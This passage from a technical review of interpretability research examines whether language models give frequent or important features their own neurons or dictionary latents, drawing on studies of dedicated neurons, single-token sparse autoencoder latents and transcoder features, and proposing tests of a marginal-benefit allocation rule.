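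Gurnee and colleagues expected the opposite for features that describe the context of a whole passage, such as whether it is in French. These features are active on many tokens in a row and affect the meaning of many words. The researchers found apparently dedicated neurons for several of them, mostly in middle layers. For example, one neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

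The contrast fits the toy models, in which important features that are often active are the hardest for other features to share dimensions with. But the two groups differ in other ways that could also explain the contrast. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so compound words exclude each other, and the toy models predict sharing for mutually exclusive features even if they are common. The two groups are also mostly in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues didn't compare how often each feature occurred with how concentrated it was on one neuron, so their results can't separate these explanations.

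It is also hard to prove that a neuron is dedicated. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on the test data. On a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest. A rare, unrelated meaning would be even easier to miss, and theory predicts that such meanings increase the loss least when added to an occupied neuron.

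A dedicated neuron can also have little effect on a model's loss. Switching off the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Larger models, which have more neurons to spare, dedicated more of them to programming languages and facts about people, but compound words and parts of speech were about as spread out in large models as in small ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may also split a broad feature, such as text in capital letters, into narrower ones with their own neurons. A probe for the broad feature then needs more neurons, even though each neuron is more specific.

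### Which tokens get their own latent

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that respond to only one token. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of these latents responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, 5.7% to the 1,000 most common tokens, and 27.8% to rarer tokens. The paper describes the middle range as a "Goldilocks zone" of tokens that are neither too rare nor too common to have their own representation.

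However, much of the peak comes from the group sizes. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the middle group contains 9,000 and the rare group about 40,000. Per thousand tokens, the shares are 5.7% for the most common group, 7.4% for the middle one and 0.7% for the rare one. Common tokens are nearly as likely as mid-frequency ones to have a latent, and rare tokens are about a tenth as likely. This looks more like the toy models' prediction than the original description did, but the latents belong to the dictionary, which favors frequent features anyway.

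### Transcoder features that match a single neuron

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is the closest thing so far to an allocation test. A *transcoder* is a dictionary that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a *neuron feature* if both its input and output directions closely match those of one neuron. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

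On average, neuron features fired more than ten times as often as other latents. In late layers, they accounted for more than half of all activations despite being a minority of the dictionary. In the Gemma models, their share of the late-layer dictionary rose from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. They were much less common in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found compound words sharing neurons.

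This does not necessarily conflict with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It found that for 82% of the latents sampled from a dictionary of one million, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. That figure counts each latent once, however rarely it fires, so it can be true even if a small set of frequent latents matches neurons well. The two studies also used different kinds of dictionaries.

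Rare features did much worse on single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 1,500 two-word phrases and selected the neuron and the latent that best detected each one. The latent's strongest activation was on the right phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. The selected neurons still averaged 0.988 out of 1 as detectors, so a high probe score alone can't establish that a neuron represents a phrase. In a Gemma model with expert layers, which has many more neurons, single neurons matched 20% of the phrases. That fits the idea that rare features get their own neurons when a model has enough neurons, though expert layers also change which features compete.

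A matched neuron isn't necessarily dedicated to one feature. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fired only about a third as often as their neurons. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of latents, but their weaker ones were more mixed. The toy networks that computed absolute values had similar neurons, each with one primary feature and weaker secondary ones.

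All of this agrees with the toy predictions, but the comparison of firing rates is valid only if the other latents are real features, and many may not be. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million latents each, differing only in their random starting weights, only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other run. Roughly half of those were neuron features. In some transcoders, many of the other latents stayed close to their random starting directions. If these latents are artifacts, their low firing rates are not evidence about rare features in the language model.

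The share of a dictionary's latents that seem to match neurons also depends partly on the starting weights, which the researcher chooses. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder from the neurons' own directions, 92% of its latents ended up with input directions at least moderately similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% from a random start, and the loss was the same. The result for two-word phrases is more trustworthy because it comes from checking neurons directly, using phrases chosen from ordinary text.

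### No direct test of the marginal-benefit rule

No published study seems to have tested the marginal-benefit rule directly in a trained language model. The neuron counts of Dravid and colleagues fit one version of the rule, but only if importance follows a power law, which they didn't measure. A direct test would estimate how much the loss falls when each feature gets slightly more capacity. It would then check whether this benefit is about equal for features with partial shares of a dimension and at least as high for features with their own dimension.

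Existing models would allow simpler tests. Sarkar and Deka suggest tracking individual latents across students of different widths to see whether features disappear in the predicted order. Measuring importance and frequency separately would help, since mean squared activation combines them.

Token vectors may be even easier to start with, because they don't require a dictionary. Under the rough rule from the large-$n$ theory, a feature's space is proportional to $\sqrt{I_ip_i\ln(1/p_i)}$. If two tokens are equally important, and one makes up 0.1% of the text and the other 0.001%, the first should have nearly eight times as much space. The exact ratio is doubtful, because the rule assumes independent features and squared error, while language models predict exactly one next token and train on cross-entropy. But one could check, with little more than the weights and a table of token counts,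 whether common tokens overlap less with the others and whether the difference shrinks in wider models.
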